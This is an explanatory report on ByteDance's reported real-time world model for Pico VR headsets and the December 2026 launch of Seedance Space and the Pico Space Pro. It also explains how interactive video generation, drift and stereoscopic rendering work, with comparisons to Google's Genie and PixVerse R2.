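# ByteDance's plan to challenge Meta and Apple in virtual reality with worlds generated in the cloud

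## What was reported in September 2026, and the background

ByteDance is the Beijing company behind the short-video app TikTok and Doubao, China's most popular AI chatbot. It also owns Pico, which makes virtual-reality headsets. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was preparing an AI model that would generate a three-dimensional world around the wearer of a Pico headset and change it as the wearer spoke or moved. Servers would generate the picture and stream it to the headset (cloud generation). The headset would then need less computing power, so it could be simpler and cheaper, and ByteDance could compete with Meta and Apple more on AI models and data centres than on hardware.

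On December 2, 2026, ByteDance launched a model and a headset together, and neither quite matches the plan Bloomberg described. The model, Seedance Space, makes immersive video from a sentence of text. It may be a first stage of that plan or a separate product. The headset, the Pico Space Pro, has its own powerful processor and an introductory price of 13,499 yuan, according to 智东西's report from the launch event, *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026).

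### Bloomberg's report of September 7

Bloomberg's story appeared on September 7, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran it the next day as *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026). The story relies on people familiar with the matter who asked for anonymity because the information was private. They said that Zhang Yiming, who founded ByteDance with Liang Rubo in 2012, was personally overseeing the model, coordinating the company's business units and committing AI resources and computing capacity to the work. They described the model as an extension of Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, that would let users create interactive worlds for live streams, short dramas and games. The model could launch as soon as October, though one of them cautioned that the timing was uncertain and plans might change.

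Bloomberg's performance figures for the model, 20 frames per second and a latency of about 0.05 seconds, come from one person. Latency is the delay between an input and the response to it, but Bloomberg doesn't specify which input and response the figure covers. At 20 frames per second each frame lasts exactly 0.05 seconds, so the latency figure may just be the time the model takes to produce a frame. The source may instead have meant the total delay between a user's movement and the changed picture in the headset, including the network, which is a much harder target. Whether either would be fast enough for a headset is a separate question. Bloomberg gives no source for its statement that the worlds respond to Pico users' voices or movements, but the statement comes directly before the speed figures and probably has the same source.

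The claims about cheaper headsets are less well supported. Bloomberg says, without citing a source, that the model is meant to lower the upfront cost of virtual reality by moving the heavy computation to the cloud, and that this would "open a path for cheaper and less sophisticated hardware". It adds, again without a source, that fast generation might lead companies to compete for users on AI models, computing infrastructure and content platforms rather than on hardware specifications. Both statements appear to be the reporters' inferences from the design they had heard about. Bloomberg cites no one as saying that ByteDance is developing a cheap headset.

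Other outlets stated the reasoning more firmly. On the same day Constantin (2026), in *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming*, wrote of generation in the cloud: "That last detail is the strategy." She argued that a contest over models, cloud capacity and distribution would suit ByteDance, which already has all three. She may well be right, but her argument is about what the design would permit, and she noted that her outlet had not verified Bloomberg's account. The closest the sources themselves come to stating a strategy is Zhang's reported view of the model as a "flywheel" linking ByteDance's AI models and cloud computing with its content platforms and Pico's hardware. Presumably, more content would draw more people to headsets, and the larger audience would justify more content and servers. Cheap headsets would help, but the idea doesn't require them.

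ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. In China, 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动新AI模型曝光* (2026) retold the Bloomberg story and credited it. A short item of September 8, 财联社's *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026), attributes the news to a STAR Market Daily reporter, but its wording follows Bloomberg's closely and it leaves out the speed figures, so it is poor evidence of a second source. However, 李's *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* (2026), published in the National Business Daily on September 9, reported that ByteDance had made no official response and that a person familiar with the matter had called some of the market rumours untrue. 李 does not specify which ones, so the denial could concern the launch date, the speed, Zhang's role or a detail that Bloomberg never printed.

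The project's existence is much better sourced than its details. In 2025 The Information cited four people with knowledge of the matter, who described a ByteDance model that would generate realistic worlds for users to explore. The Chinese outlet 36Kr later reported on the project from its own sources inside the company's AI department. The figures of 20 frames and 0.05 seconds come only from a single Bloomberg source.

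### Headsets, game engines and world models

A virtual-reality headset holds two small displays, or two halves of one display, behind lenses close to the eyes. Each eye sees the scene from a slightly different position, and the brain interprets the differences as depth. Cameras and motion sensors track the wearer's head, and the headset keeps adjusting both pictures so that a virtual room appears to stand still as the wearer turns. 智东西 reports that the Space Pro refreshes its displays 90 times a second, which leaves about 11 milliseconds for each refresh. Many headsets can also show live camera video of the real room, called passthrough, and place virtual objects in it, which is known as mixed reality.

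A headset handles both sensing and drawing, and the Space Pro divides them between two chips. 辛 (2026), in *PICO Space Pro 正式发布，构建虚实融合的智能空间体验*, describes a Qualcomm processor that runs the applications and draws the scene for both eyes, and a second chip of Pico's own design, Luna, that handles 13 sensors, tracks the eyes and hands, and maps the room. Cloud generation would move much of the drawing to a server but little of the sensing, because the cameras are on the wearer's head and the headset needs their readings immediately. A device made for ByteDance's reported plan would still need displays, lenses, cameras and a way to track movement.

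In an ordinary virtual-reality game, a game engine, the software in which developers build and run the game, draws the scene. Developers make the scene beforehand: shapes built from small triangles, images for their surfaces, lights, and rules for how things move. While the game runs, the engine repeatedly reads the player's input and updates the position and state of the objects. It then places a virtual camera where each eye would be, calculates which surfaces are visible from each camera and how light falls on them, and writes the pixels. A wardrobe behind the player stays in memory at its coordinates, so it is still there when the player turns back. The views for the two eyes are consistent because the engine draws both from the same objects. The drawback is that developers have to make every object in the scene.

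World models work differently, although the term is loose. Cheng, in *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, defines them as AI systems that understand and simulate physical or digital environments, which is broad enough to include systems for training robots and self-driving cars. 李 quotes Wu Wei, the founder of a Chinese start-up in the field, warning that companies are stretching the definition without limit, much as they did with "metaverse". The kind relevant to ByteDance's plan generates a scene frame by frame and changes it in response to the user's actions. Google's Genie is the usual comparison, and Hayden (2026), in *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google’s Genie*, expected ByteDance's model to work similarly.

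Such a model takes the frames so far, the user's description of the scene and the user's latest action, and produces a next frame that fits them. It has learned from a lot of video what tends to follow what, so it need not keep a list of objects or triangles, and nobody has to build the room. But the wardrobe now persists only as long as the model keeps its frames consistent, and there is no shared geometry from which to easily draw a second picture for the other eye. Computing costs change too. A game studio pays its artists once and the customer's own chip draws the images, whereas a generated world needs a large model to run for every user during every second of use. zhangxinyue (2025), writing about the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li's work on world models, names lower demand for graphics processors as one of her team's aims.

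Two similar techniques are easy to confuse with this one. In cloud gaming, the server runs an ordinary game engine and streams the result, so people still have to build the scene. Other AI systems generate three-dimensional objects once, and an engine then draws them in the usual way. ByteDance released a model of this kind, Seed3D 2.0, in April 2026. The newly reported model belongs in Genie's class because its worlds are said to respond to voice and movement. Bloomberg's phrase "real-time spatial video" is not enough to show this, since the industry uses "spatial video" for almost any video with depth, including recordings that a viewer can only watch.

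### Pico under ByteDance

Zhou Hongwei founded Pico in 2015 after nearly ten years at the hardware manufacturer Goertek. ByteDance's founder was also interested in the field. According to Osawa, in *ByteDance’s VR Unit Stumbles in Early Effort to Challenge Meta*, ByteDance engineers were working on a confidential project for augmented-reality glasses in 2020. The company bought Pico in 2021. Osawa dates the purchase to April, while 王, in *字节PICO管理层更迭*, places it in the second half of the year and gives the price as about 9 billion yuan.

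ByteDance then tried to grow the hardware business by the methods of a consumer internet company, spending heavily on subsidies and marketing to raise headset sales. 王 attributes the disappointing result to weak consumer demand for headsets and to content that did not keep the people who bought one. In 2023 Pico shed some of its non-core businesses and cut its staff substantially. ByteDance denied rumours that it was gradually closing the unit and said its view of the long-term value of such devices had not changed.

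The research did continue. 钛媒体's *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？*, a commentary published the day after the Space Pro's launch, cites an account by Yang Zhenyuan, a ByteDance vice president for technology. According to Yang, after buying Pico the company pursued both sales and long-term work on the underlying technology, then gave up the sales push and kept the team for the technology work. 钛媒体 dates the end of the sales push to late 2023. Road to VR's *Pico Reportedly Releasing Vision Pro Competitor in 2026 with Self-developed Chip*, citing a talk by Yang, reports that the team's work included a chip for mixed-reality video that Pico had begun in 2022. By July 2025, Fortune (2025) was citing a report that Pico was building a new mixed-reality headset.

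Pico had decided on a headset with powerful onboard processing, and had spent years on its chip, well before Bloomberg's sources described a model that would make such processing less necessary. If ByteDance does intend to sell simple headsets that rely on the cloud, the Space Pro probably did not start out as one.

On July 21, 2026, Zhou stepped down as head of Pico, citing personal plans, and Li Xiaokai took over. Li has a doctorate from Yale, where he worked on optoelectronic materials and devices, and had spent years working on ByteDance's hardware. 王 reads the appointment as a sign that Pico now puts hardware research ahead of market share. Li himself stressed content when he summed up the industry's troubles at the December launch as five Cs, the first three all standing for content and the other two for comfort and cost. By then Pico had released ten headsets in ten years and had two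 million individual users, according to 智东西. Doubao, by comparison, has more than 200 million users a day. A business of Pico's size could hardly expect outside studios to fill its catalogue, and a model that makes content on request would bear directly on the content problem Li described.

### Why ByteDance came back to the field

ByteDance's renewed interest in headsets followed from its plans for AI. In June 2026, 36Kr reported the company's four AI priorities for the year, which Cheng lists in English. The first is world models, and the others are to keep Seedance among the world's top video generators, improve the company's coding models, and earn money from Doubao.

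ByteDance came late to world models. Zhou Chang, who joined from Alibaba in 2024, began the research that year, when colleagues thought that the technical approaches and commercial uses were unclear and that leading in video was more urgent. A small research group followed in 2025. Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, ByteDance's AI research department, set a target of releasing at least one world model by the end of 2026 and measuring it against Google's Genie 3. People familiar with the work told 36Kr that progress had been too slow, and one person close to Seed said Wu had repeatedly told internal meetings that the results fell short of expectations. A member of Seed said ByteDance was about 10 percent behind the best systems in internal tests early in the year, but did not explain what the tests measured.

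The department then reorganised. After the Lunar New Year it set up a group under Fan Haoqi, a former Meta researcher, to work on 3D simulation for entertainment and games. The Seedance team had meanwhile begun working on what it calls dynamic generation, in which a user gives instructions while a video is being made and the picture and plot change accordingly. The model Bloomberg describes, which is developed from Seedance, seems closer to the Seedance team's work than to Fan's, although the two efforts may have merged under Zhang's supervision.

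36Kr's sources said that world models had the largest data budget of any of ByteDance's model directions, an eight-figure sum in yuan, or between $1.5 million and $15 million at Cheng's exchange rate. One data supplier put ByteDance's spending at three to four times that of other companies. The budget is small for a company that, as The Star reports, had just secured a loan of about $30 billion. But it covers only training data, and computing is likely to be the greater expense, so the fact that world models rank first is better evidence of ByteDance's intent than the size of the budget.

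Part of the attraction was that ByteDance was falling behind elsewhere in AI. On August 6 Liang Rubo, now chief executive, told employees that the company would accept a weaker short-term position in the global AI race to build a stronger technical foundation. He named Seedance as a model at the frontier, as Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) reports. In a commentary on the Bloomberg story, 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026) describes world models as a second front for a company whose language models trail the leaders. It argues that world models depend more on video than on text, and that ByteDance has a great deal of video from years of uploads to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. People who already own Pico headsets could be the first to try the results.

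Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom 李 interviewed, is less convinced that the advantage carries over. He acknowledges that ByteDance has data, engineers and experience with large-scale computing. But its strength is recommending flat video in a feed, and he sees a technological gap between that and generating three-dimensional spaces that respond in real time. In his view, ByteDance also lacks data on physical interaction in virtual reality and is comparatively weak in physical simulation. Guo expects world models to take three to five years to become usable on a large scale. He still thinks ByteDance has to be in the field, because a company that stays out risks losing its place if people move from feeds to interactive worlds. Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, has defended the video-based approach, arguing that a model can learn from the huge stock of existing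 footage without much special data collection.

### The postponement and the launch

Pico first showed an outline of its new headset in March 2026 under the name Project Swan. In August it announced the product name, Space Pro, and a launch event in Beijing on September 2. On August 24 it canceled the launch and moved the release to the fourth quarter (Reeves, 2026). According to a machine translation of the notice in UploadVR's *Pico Space Pro Appears To Receive FCC Certification Following Delay To Q4*, Pico said that the hardware and software were at an advanced stage, but that in the final round of user testing it had "discovered an exciting new opportunity" and wanted more time for "a major upgrade to the software experience".

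Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks later. Hayden wrote that the new model might be the reason for the delay, though this was unclear. Another possible reason was a worldwide shortage of components, which was driving up the price of memory, storage and reportedly Qualcomm's processors. Road to VR's *Pico Space Pro Clears FCC Following Cancelled September Reveal* discussed the shortage again a little later. The FCC, the US regulator for wireless devices, had certified the Space Pro one day before the cancelled event. The certification suggests that the hardware design was essentially finished, which fits Pico's explanation, but it doesn't show whether Pico could buy enough parts at a tolerable price.

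钛媒体 goes furthest, describing the three months as a rush to adapt a headset developed at the usual pace of hardware to ByteDance's newest AI models. It cites no source for this, but the product that appeared on December 2 gives the claim some support. The Doubao assistant now worked throughout the system and could see what the wearer saw, and users could generate small three-dimensional applications by describing them. There was also Seedance Space, which ByteDance called the world's first model for generating immersive video. *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space* (李, 2026) reports that it builds on Seedance 2.5, which was released only on July 31. Any of these could have been the "opportunity" mentioned in August. Pico's notice mentions neither Seedance nor a world model, and the link between the delay and the model in Bloomberg's report is still the commentators' inference.

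## How a video model can respond to a user in real time

Bloomberg's sources described the new model as an extension of Seedance, which makes finished clips. Version 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds of video and sound in one pass, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), and the user can extend the result in further rounds. The user writes a description, perhaps adding reference images or recordings, but can't change the video by pressing a key or turning their head while the model generates it.

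By June 2025, ByteDance researchers had retrained an ordinary video generator to produce a continuous stream that a user can steer, as described in *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Newer systems have surpassed it in some respects, but the paper reports hardware, speed and delay together, which companies seldom do for their products. ByteDance has not described the design of the newly reported model, which may or may not use the same method.

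### Why an ordinary video generator cannot take input midway

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, engineers add random noise to real videos, and the model learns to remove it. To make a new video, a server starts from pure noise and runs the model repeatedly, and each run removes a little more of the noise.

The model puts the whole clip through this process at once. At every run it compares each part of the clip with all the others, a computation known as attention, so later moments influence earlier ones just as strongly as the reverse. This helps to make the clip coherent. For example, if a man sits down at the end, there can be a chair behind him from the start. But no frame is final until the whole clip is. *Matrix-game 2.0* (2025), a paper on an open-source interactive world model, gives this as the reason why such generators can't adapt to commands as they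 come in. The amount of computation attention needs also rises with the square of the clip's length, so a clip twice as long needs about four times as much.

Extending a clip avoids part of the problem. The model receives the last few frames of one clip as the beginning of the next, so a server can stream a long video in pieces, and the user can change the instructions between them. Lin and colleagues put the usual length of a piece at five seconds, so a command could take that long to have any effect. Errors also build up after a few extensions.

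### Generating frames in order

Lin and colleagues began with a trained diffusion model of 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model works on compressed video rather than directly on pixels. A separate network compresses the video by a factor of eight in height and width and four in time, so a picture of 736 by 416 pixels becomes a grid of 92 by 52, and four successive frames become one.

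The researchers then restricted the model's attention so that each compressed frame depends only on the text prompt, earlier frames and itself. A server running the altered model can finish and send each frame before generating the next, and a command that arrives in between can still influence what follows. Chatbots produce their answers in much the same way, but generate one word fragment at a time instead of a whole compressed frame.

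Generating frames in order also means that earlier frames no longer change, so the server can store the numbers it computed from them and reuse them for each new frame. But the stored data would grow with every frame, and so would the time needed to use it. Lin and colleagues therefore limited the model to the last 30 compressed frames, or five seconds of video, plus the prompt and the first frame. This keeps speed and memory use constant however long the session lasts.

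Another large saving came from cutting the number of runs. A technique called distillation trains a fast model to reach in a few runs roughly what a slow one reaches in many. CausVid, an earlier streaming model, needs four runs, and MAGI-1, another streaming model, needs eight. Lin and colleagues' model needs one. They used distillation only to prepare the model for adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell generated frames from real ones while the generator learns to produce frames that pass as real. Their model also processes one frame per run, where comparable one-run methods process two, which halves the work.

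The model receives the user's actions as a control signal with each new frame. Lin and colleagues trained one version that animates a person from a sequence of body poses, and another that follows the position and direction of a camera. A headset would need camera control. The researchers extracted the camera's path from each training video and gave it to the model along with the frames, so that the model learned how a scene changes as the camera moves. In use, a keyboard and mouse can supply the path, and a headset's head tracking could too.

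In tests of camera control against three earlier systems, the model scored best on three of six measures. CameraCtrl 2 did best on geometric consistency, which a headset wearer would probably notice most, scoring 88.70 to the model's 81.25.

The camera version also has no input for actions such as opening a door or picking up a cup. To add one, engineers need training videos that come with a record of the actions. *Matrix-game 2.0* lists the shortage of such videos, and the cost of collecting them, among the field's main obstacles. Guo Tao's doubts about ByteDance's data concerned this kind of material, which uploads to Douyin mostly don't provide.

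### Frame rate and response time

Lin and colleagues compared their model, AAPT, with three others that can stream video. All the figures are for Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor for data centres.

| Model | Parameters | H100s | Resolution | Frames per second | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAPT | 8 billion | 1 | 736 × 416 | 24.8 | 0.16 s |
| AAPT | 8 billion | 8 | 1280 × 720 | 24.2 | 0.17 s |
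| CausVid | 5 billion | 1 | 640 × 352 | 9.4 | 1.30 s |
| MAGI-1 | 24 billion | 8 | 736 × 416 | 3.43 | 7.00 s |
| SkyReels-V2 | 14 billion | 8 | 960 × 544 | 0.89 | 4.50 s |

AAPT generates 24.8 frames per second, or one every 0.04 seconds, but its delay is 0.16 seconds because each compressed frame holds four video frames. The server has to finish the compressed frame before it can show any of the four. MAGI-1 works in blocks of 24 frames, so at 3.43 frames per second each block takes 7.0 seconds. Its developers report that with 24 H100s it reaches 24 frames per second at 1280 by 720. The video would then look smooth, but each block would still cover a full second, so a command would take at least about that long to show.

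These figures somewhat understate the delay, because a command rarely arrives exactly when the model begins a new block. If it arrives just afterwards, the current block has to finish before the next can reflect it. On a server that only just keeps pace with the video, AAPT would therefore take between 0.16 and 0.32 seconds to respond, or 0.24 on average, excluding network delay.

Bloomberg's latency figure of 50 milliseconds equals the time per frame at 20 frames per second. A model that generated four frames at a time, as AAPT does, would have 200 milliseconds for each block. To deliver a block in 50 milliseconds, it would have to run four times as fast as the video plays. ByteDance would then have little reason to limit the video to 20 frames per second, unless each server was dividing its time among several users. The new model may generate single frames, which would be a real advance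 on the 2025 design, or Bloomberg's source may have simply divided one second by 20. The second explanation seems likelier because it requires no new technique.

The figure is unlikely to include the network, because generating one frame can take up all 50 milliseconds.

Extra processors did not shorten AAPT's delay either. When Lin and colleagues used eight times the hardware to produce three times as many pixels, the delay stayed almost the same. The output was still a single flat picture, but a headset needs one for each eye.

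### Drift and forgetting

When a model generates each frame from its own earlier output, its errors accumulate. It treats a slightly wrong colour or outline as part of the scene, adds another error in the next frame, and after a while the picture degrades. Researchers call this drift. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) say in *Genie 3* that drift makes generating a world frame by frame generally harder than generating an entire video. In Lin and colleagues' tests on one-minute videos, SkyReels-V2, MAGI-1 and ByteDance's own diffusion model all showed strong errors after 20 to 30 seconds.

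Training is part of the cause. Engineers often train a model to predict the next frame from real preceding frames, so it doesn't have to continue from its own flawed frames until it is in use. When Lin and colleagues ran their adversarial training this way, the picture began to go badly wrong within a few frames. They then had the generator continue from its own output during training instead, as it would for a user.

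The length of the training videos also mattered. Single shots in most collections last eight seconds on average, and a model trained on short shots does badly on long ones. Lin and colleagues had the generator produce a full minute of video and gave it to the second network in overlapping ten-second segments. Because that network only has to judge whether a segment looks real, the method doesn't need real minute-long videos. On VBench, a standard set of quality measures, training at 60 seconds instead of 10 raised the temporal quality score for one-minute videos from 85.86 to 89.79. Frame quality rose from 57.92 to 62.16, although a version trained at 20 seconds scored higher, at 65.69.

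These methods reduced drift but did not eliminate it. AAPT's score for keeping the main subject consistent fell from 96.22 in five-second videos to 87.15 in one-minute videos, while the diffusion model's fell from 94.58 to 82.38. At five minutes, AAPT still produced a picture, but with artifacts. Single-run generation could also create defects that stayed in the scene for a long time, because training for consistency also preserves mistakes.

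A generated picture can stay sharp but show things in the wrong place. In describing its Lyra 2 system, NVIDIA distinguishes drift from "spatial forgetting", which shows when the camera returns to a place it has already visited. AAPT is prone to spatial forgetting because of its five-second window. If a user turns away from a wardrobe for ten seconds, the frames that contained it have left the window. Unless the wardrobe was in the first frame, the model has only indirect traces from which to redraw it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can have difficulty maintaining the scene, and they attribute this to both the window and the second network's ten-second segments.

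The problem was much worse in 2024. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described Oasis, a generated imitation of the game Minecraft in which looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to replace the world with a new one. Someone at a monitor can learn to avoid doing this, but a headset wearer looks away from things all the time, so forgetting would probably be a more serious fault in ByteDance's planned product than in a game on a screen.

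If a model has to process the whole history of a session for every new frame, each frame takes longer than the last, and if engineers compress the history, details disappear. World Labs, Fei-Fei Li's company, tried another approach in a model called RTFM, which stores past frames with their camera positions and retrieves only the nearby ones for each new frame. The work per frame then need not grow with the length of the session, and World Labs was aiming for real-time speed on a single H100. Lyra 2 also uses the geometry of each frame to find relevant earlier ones. But stored views are reliable only while nothing moves. Changing worlds, and worlds that users can affect, matter most for ByteDance's purposes, and World Labs described both as future extensions.

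### Google's Genie and PixVerse R2

Google announced Genie 3 on August 5, 2025, two months after ByteDance's paper. It runs at 24 frames per second and 720p, much like AAPT on eight H100s, but its memory is far longer. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. In one of their examples, the trees beside a building stay the same as they go in and out of view. This consistency emerged from training, without a built-in three-dimensional map. The user can move around and type changes, such as different weather or a new character, but characters can directly perform only a limited range of actions.

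Google's public version, *Project Genie*, is a research prototype that runs on Genie 3. It limits each world to 60 seconds and comes with a warning that characters sometimes respond with a longer delay. 李 reports that Google told the 2026 Game Developers Conference that worlds stay coherent for about a minute, up from a few seconds in the initial version.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4* on October 27 (October 28 in Beijing). *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that a scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That comparison is with the trial version of Genie 3, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). Two minutes is therefore a clear improvement on the version the public could use, but not obviously an improvement on the "several minutes" in Google's 2025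 announcement. Gangwar gives no resolution, frame rate or delay for the new model. Google calls it early and experimental, and longer sessions can still produce visual inconsistencies.

Genie 4 also generates sound, including dialogue, but the more important change for consistency is that it works with a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The language model breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a fire on a kitchen stove, where smoke should follow, then the sprinklers should go off, and then the people in the room should react. A model that only continues the picture may produce plausible flames without any of these effects. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page likewise says Gemini models help keep a simulation coherent.

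Video models had trouble following physical laws. 李 cites Apple-π, a benchmark of physical laws that researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published in July 2026, on which even the leading models scored only 0.473. The researchers concluded that the models were matching visual patterns and had no stable way to track the physical state of a scene. Google advertises better physics in Genie 4, such as in collisions and aerodynamics.

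More detailed evidence about response times is available for PixVerse R2, a world model that its Chinese developer, 爱诗科技, has opened to the public on the web. For 雷峰网's *越大越强，不再是 LLM 的专利*, published in September 2026, reporters recorded the network traffic of one continuous browser session in a generated winter palace, during which they gave the model eight text prompts over about 119.5 seconds. While the user steered with the keyboard, the browser sent an action message about every 30 milliseconds, even while the server was handling a prompt.

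Text took much longer, with a median of 1.33 seconds before the server reported that it had updated the prompt and 4.27 seconds before its final confirmation. 雷峰网 notes that 1.33 seconds is not the time until the user sees the full change. The rate of 33 messages a second also doesn't measure how quickly the picture responds to the keyboard, because the browser can send messages faster than the model acts on them. Still, the log shows why a single latency figure for a world that responds to "voices or movements" is not very informative. A wearer who asks aloud for rain may not mind waiting a second or two, but would mind if the view took that long to follow a step forward.

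雷峰网 also tried an interactive film of about 20 minutes on the same service. The film combined live generation with eight scenes prepared in advance at 1080p, which let its makers control the story's key moments. This is a practical way to deal with drift, but it requires some of the production work that generated worlds are supposed to save.

PixVerse's claims about picture quality call for some caution. When it launched R1, the predecessor to R2, the company claimed real-time output at 1080p, but a later announcement presented 720p as an improvement on 480p.

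### What ByteDance has shown

ByteDance first showed its world model publicly in October 2026, at a technology show staged by Douyin Group, its Chinese business. 量子位's *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」* (2026) describes the demonstration by Tim, a presenter from the video channel 影视飓风. From one sentence of text, the system generated a room as a tiny person would see it. Using a keyboard and mouse, Tim flew through the room on a paper plane, called up a spoon and climbed on it, and opened a door into outer space.

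The spoon and the door go beyond the camera control of the 2025 paper, since they involve adding objects and changing the world during the session. But the demonstration used a keyboard and mouse, not a headset, and 量子位 gives no resolution, frame rate, delay or session length. It says the model reconstructs scenes in three dimensions and keeps them consistent, but it seems to have inferred this from what happened on stage. Software that first built a three-dimensional scene and then drew it with a game engine could have produced a similar demonstration, and ByteDance works on that approach too. The demonstration is good evidence that ByteDance has some kind of interactive system, but weak evidence for the speeds in Bloomberg's report.

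ByteDance committed people as well as data to meet Wu Yonghui's target of matching Genie 3 by the end of 2026. According to ITBear's *范浩奇*, a profile of Fan Haoqi, his group offered researchers 30 to 50 percent more than the market average and recruited from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and a team of 50 people labelled training data through the Lunar New Year holiday. 字母榜 expected Zhang's personal involvement to considerably speed up the work that had disappointed Wu, and argued that dynamic generation already gave Seedance some of a world model's abilities.

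The target has become less ambitious since Wu set it, because a ByteDance model that matched Genie 3 would now be a generation behind. Google released Genie 4 seven weeks after 字母榜 judged in September that the company had been somewhat neglecting Genie in favour of its Gemini language models. The reported 20 frames per second is also slightly below Genie 3's 24, although a model for headsets might give up some speed for a sharper picture.

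On October 12, 量子位 wrote that ByteDance had not yet formally released the model it had shown on stage. ByteDance appears not to have released it by early December either. The December 2 launch included Seedance Space but apparently no interactive world model, and Wu's deadline was then about four weeks away.

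## Making a generated scene three-dimensional

The frame rates and delays reported so far are for models that generate a single flat picture. A headset needs a separate picture for each eye, and the two must be consistent. The scene must also extend beyond the edges of the display so the viewer has something to see when turning. If the viewer can walk around, near objects must also shift relative to far ones with every step, an effect called parallax.

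### Depth, head turns and movement

Human eyes are about 63 millimetres apart. When both point straight ahead, an object one metre away appears about 3.6 degrees further left to the right eye than to the left eye. For an object ten metres away, the difference is 0.36 degrees. The Space Pro's displays average 40 pixels per degree, so these shifts come to about 144 and 14 pixels. An error of three pixels in one eye would make the object at ten metres seem about eight or thirteen metres away, depending on the direction of the error.

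The shift also has to be horizontal. According to *EPIC* (Mandal, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating stereoscopic panoramas, the brain can't fuse a vertical shift, which just strains the eyes. Good cameras keep this error very small. *A Camera-Native Stereo VR180 Dataset* (Lu, 2026) compared the left and right pictures in 1,183 samples from professional immersive cameras and found a median vertical offset of 0.99 arcminutes, which is less than one pixel on the Space Pro.

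Those cameras record 180-degree stereoscopic video, or VR180. Two fisheye lenses sit side by side, about as far apart as human eyes, and each captures the half of the world in front of it. In a headset, the viewer can look around within that half. But because the cameras recorded the scene from only two points, a viewer who leans left to see behind a chair won't see what is there. Instead, the whole scene moves along with the viewer's head. The video allows only three of the six degrees of freedom needed to walk through a scene.

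ByteDance's slogan for Seedance Space, quoted in 凤凰网科技's *字节跳动发布Seedance Space，AI生成视频从二维走向三维* (2026), is an invitation to generate a scene and step straight into it, but 180-degree video can't fully deliver that.

Depth also weakens towards the sides of such a video, because the lenses are side by side only for a viewer facing forward. When the viewer turns 60 degrees, the distance between the lenses is effectively halved, and at 90 degrees one is directly behind the other. In a full panorama made this way, Mandal and colleagues measured vertical shifts of up to 4.73 pixels, the largest near 90 degrees. They corrected this by redrawing each column of the picture from a pair of eye positions facing in that column's direction, which reduced the shift to 0.04 pixels.

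### Generating both views together

A model can produce two matching pictures by generating them at the same time. *Restereo* (2025) describes a video model trained to do this. *StereoEngine* (2026), a robotics paper, uses a similar method to turn simulated footage into realistic video for a robot's two cameras. While removing noise from both views, the model can compare them and place each object consistently in both. But two views contain twice as much video as one, so comparing every part with every other part takes about four times as much computation.

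Training data is also scarce, because most cameras record only one view. The largest collection Lu lists has 396,597 clips gathered from the web, but at only 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. Lu's own videos have 7,200 by 7,200 pixels for each eye but last 37 minutes in total. ByteDance's huge stock of Douyin uploads probably helps little, since nearly all of it must be two-dimensional.

ByteDance probably can't make its world model stereoscopic just by running it twice, with the camera a few centimetres further right the second time. Mandal and colleagues tried this on ten clips with OmniRoam, a panoramic video generator that follows a camera path. Each picture looked plausible by itself, but the two did not show the same scene. The researchers matched points between the two views and counted a match as inconsistent if it was more than about one degree away from any position the geometry allowed. With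 the shifted camera, 46 percent of matches were inconsistent, compared with 1.2 percent with their own method. The pairs from the shifted camera also had about twice as much horizontal shift, which may explain some of the difference but hardly all of it.

### Deriving the second view from the first

Mandal and colleagues' own method generates only the left view and works out most of the right view from it:

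1. A video generator adapted to panoramas makes the left view, 81 frames long.
2. A second model estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows.
3. Software moves each pixel to where the right eye would see it, shifting near objects more than far ones.
4. This leaves holes beside near objects, where the right eye can see strips of background hidden from the left eye. The video generator fills in only these holes.

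The two views then agree wherever the distance estimates are right. To reduce the remaining errors, the researchers generated several versions of each video, measured their geometric consistency, and trained the generator to favour the more consistent ones. This lowered the typical error between the two eyes' views from 3.12 to 2.64 milliradians. In a separate test on 50 clips, 2.6 percent of matches were inconsistent, compared with 8.2 percent for DissolveStereo, an earlier method.

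An error of 2.64 milliradians is about six pixels on the Space Pro and roughly nine times the vertical offset in Lu's camera footage, though the two measures are not identical. A harder test compared one eye's view with the other eye's view a moment later. These can be consistent only if both show a single coherent scene, and a viewer spending several minutes in a generated world would need that consistency. The extra training raised the error on this test from 2.96 to 4.38 milliradians.

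The picture was also coarse. The left view was 896 pixels wide for a full 360 degrees, or 2.5 pixels per degree. Another model enlarged both views to 4K, processing them together so the added detail matched. But 4K over a full circle is only about 11 pixels per degree, roughly a quarter of what the Space Pro can display.

Other researchers don't explicitly shift pixels. The model in *StereoWorld* (2025), which was trained to produce depth maps along with the colour pictures, generates the entire right-eye video using the left-eye video as a guide. A bad depth estimate then can't directly misplace an object, but the model has to redraw everything that the other method would copy.

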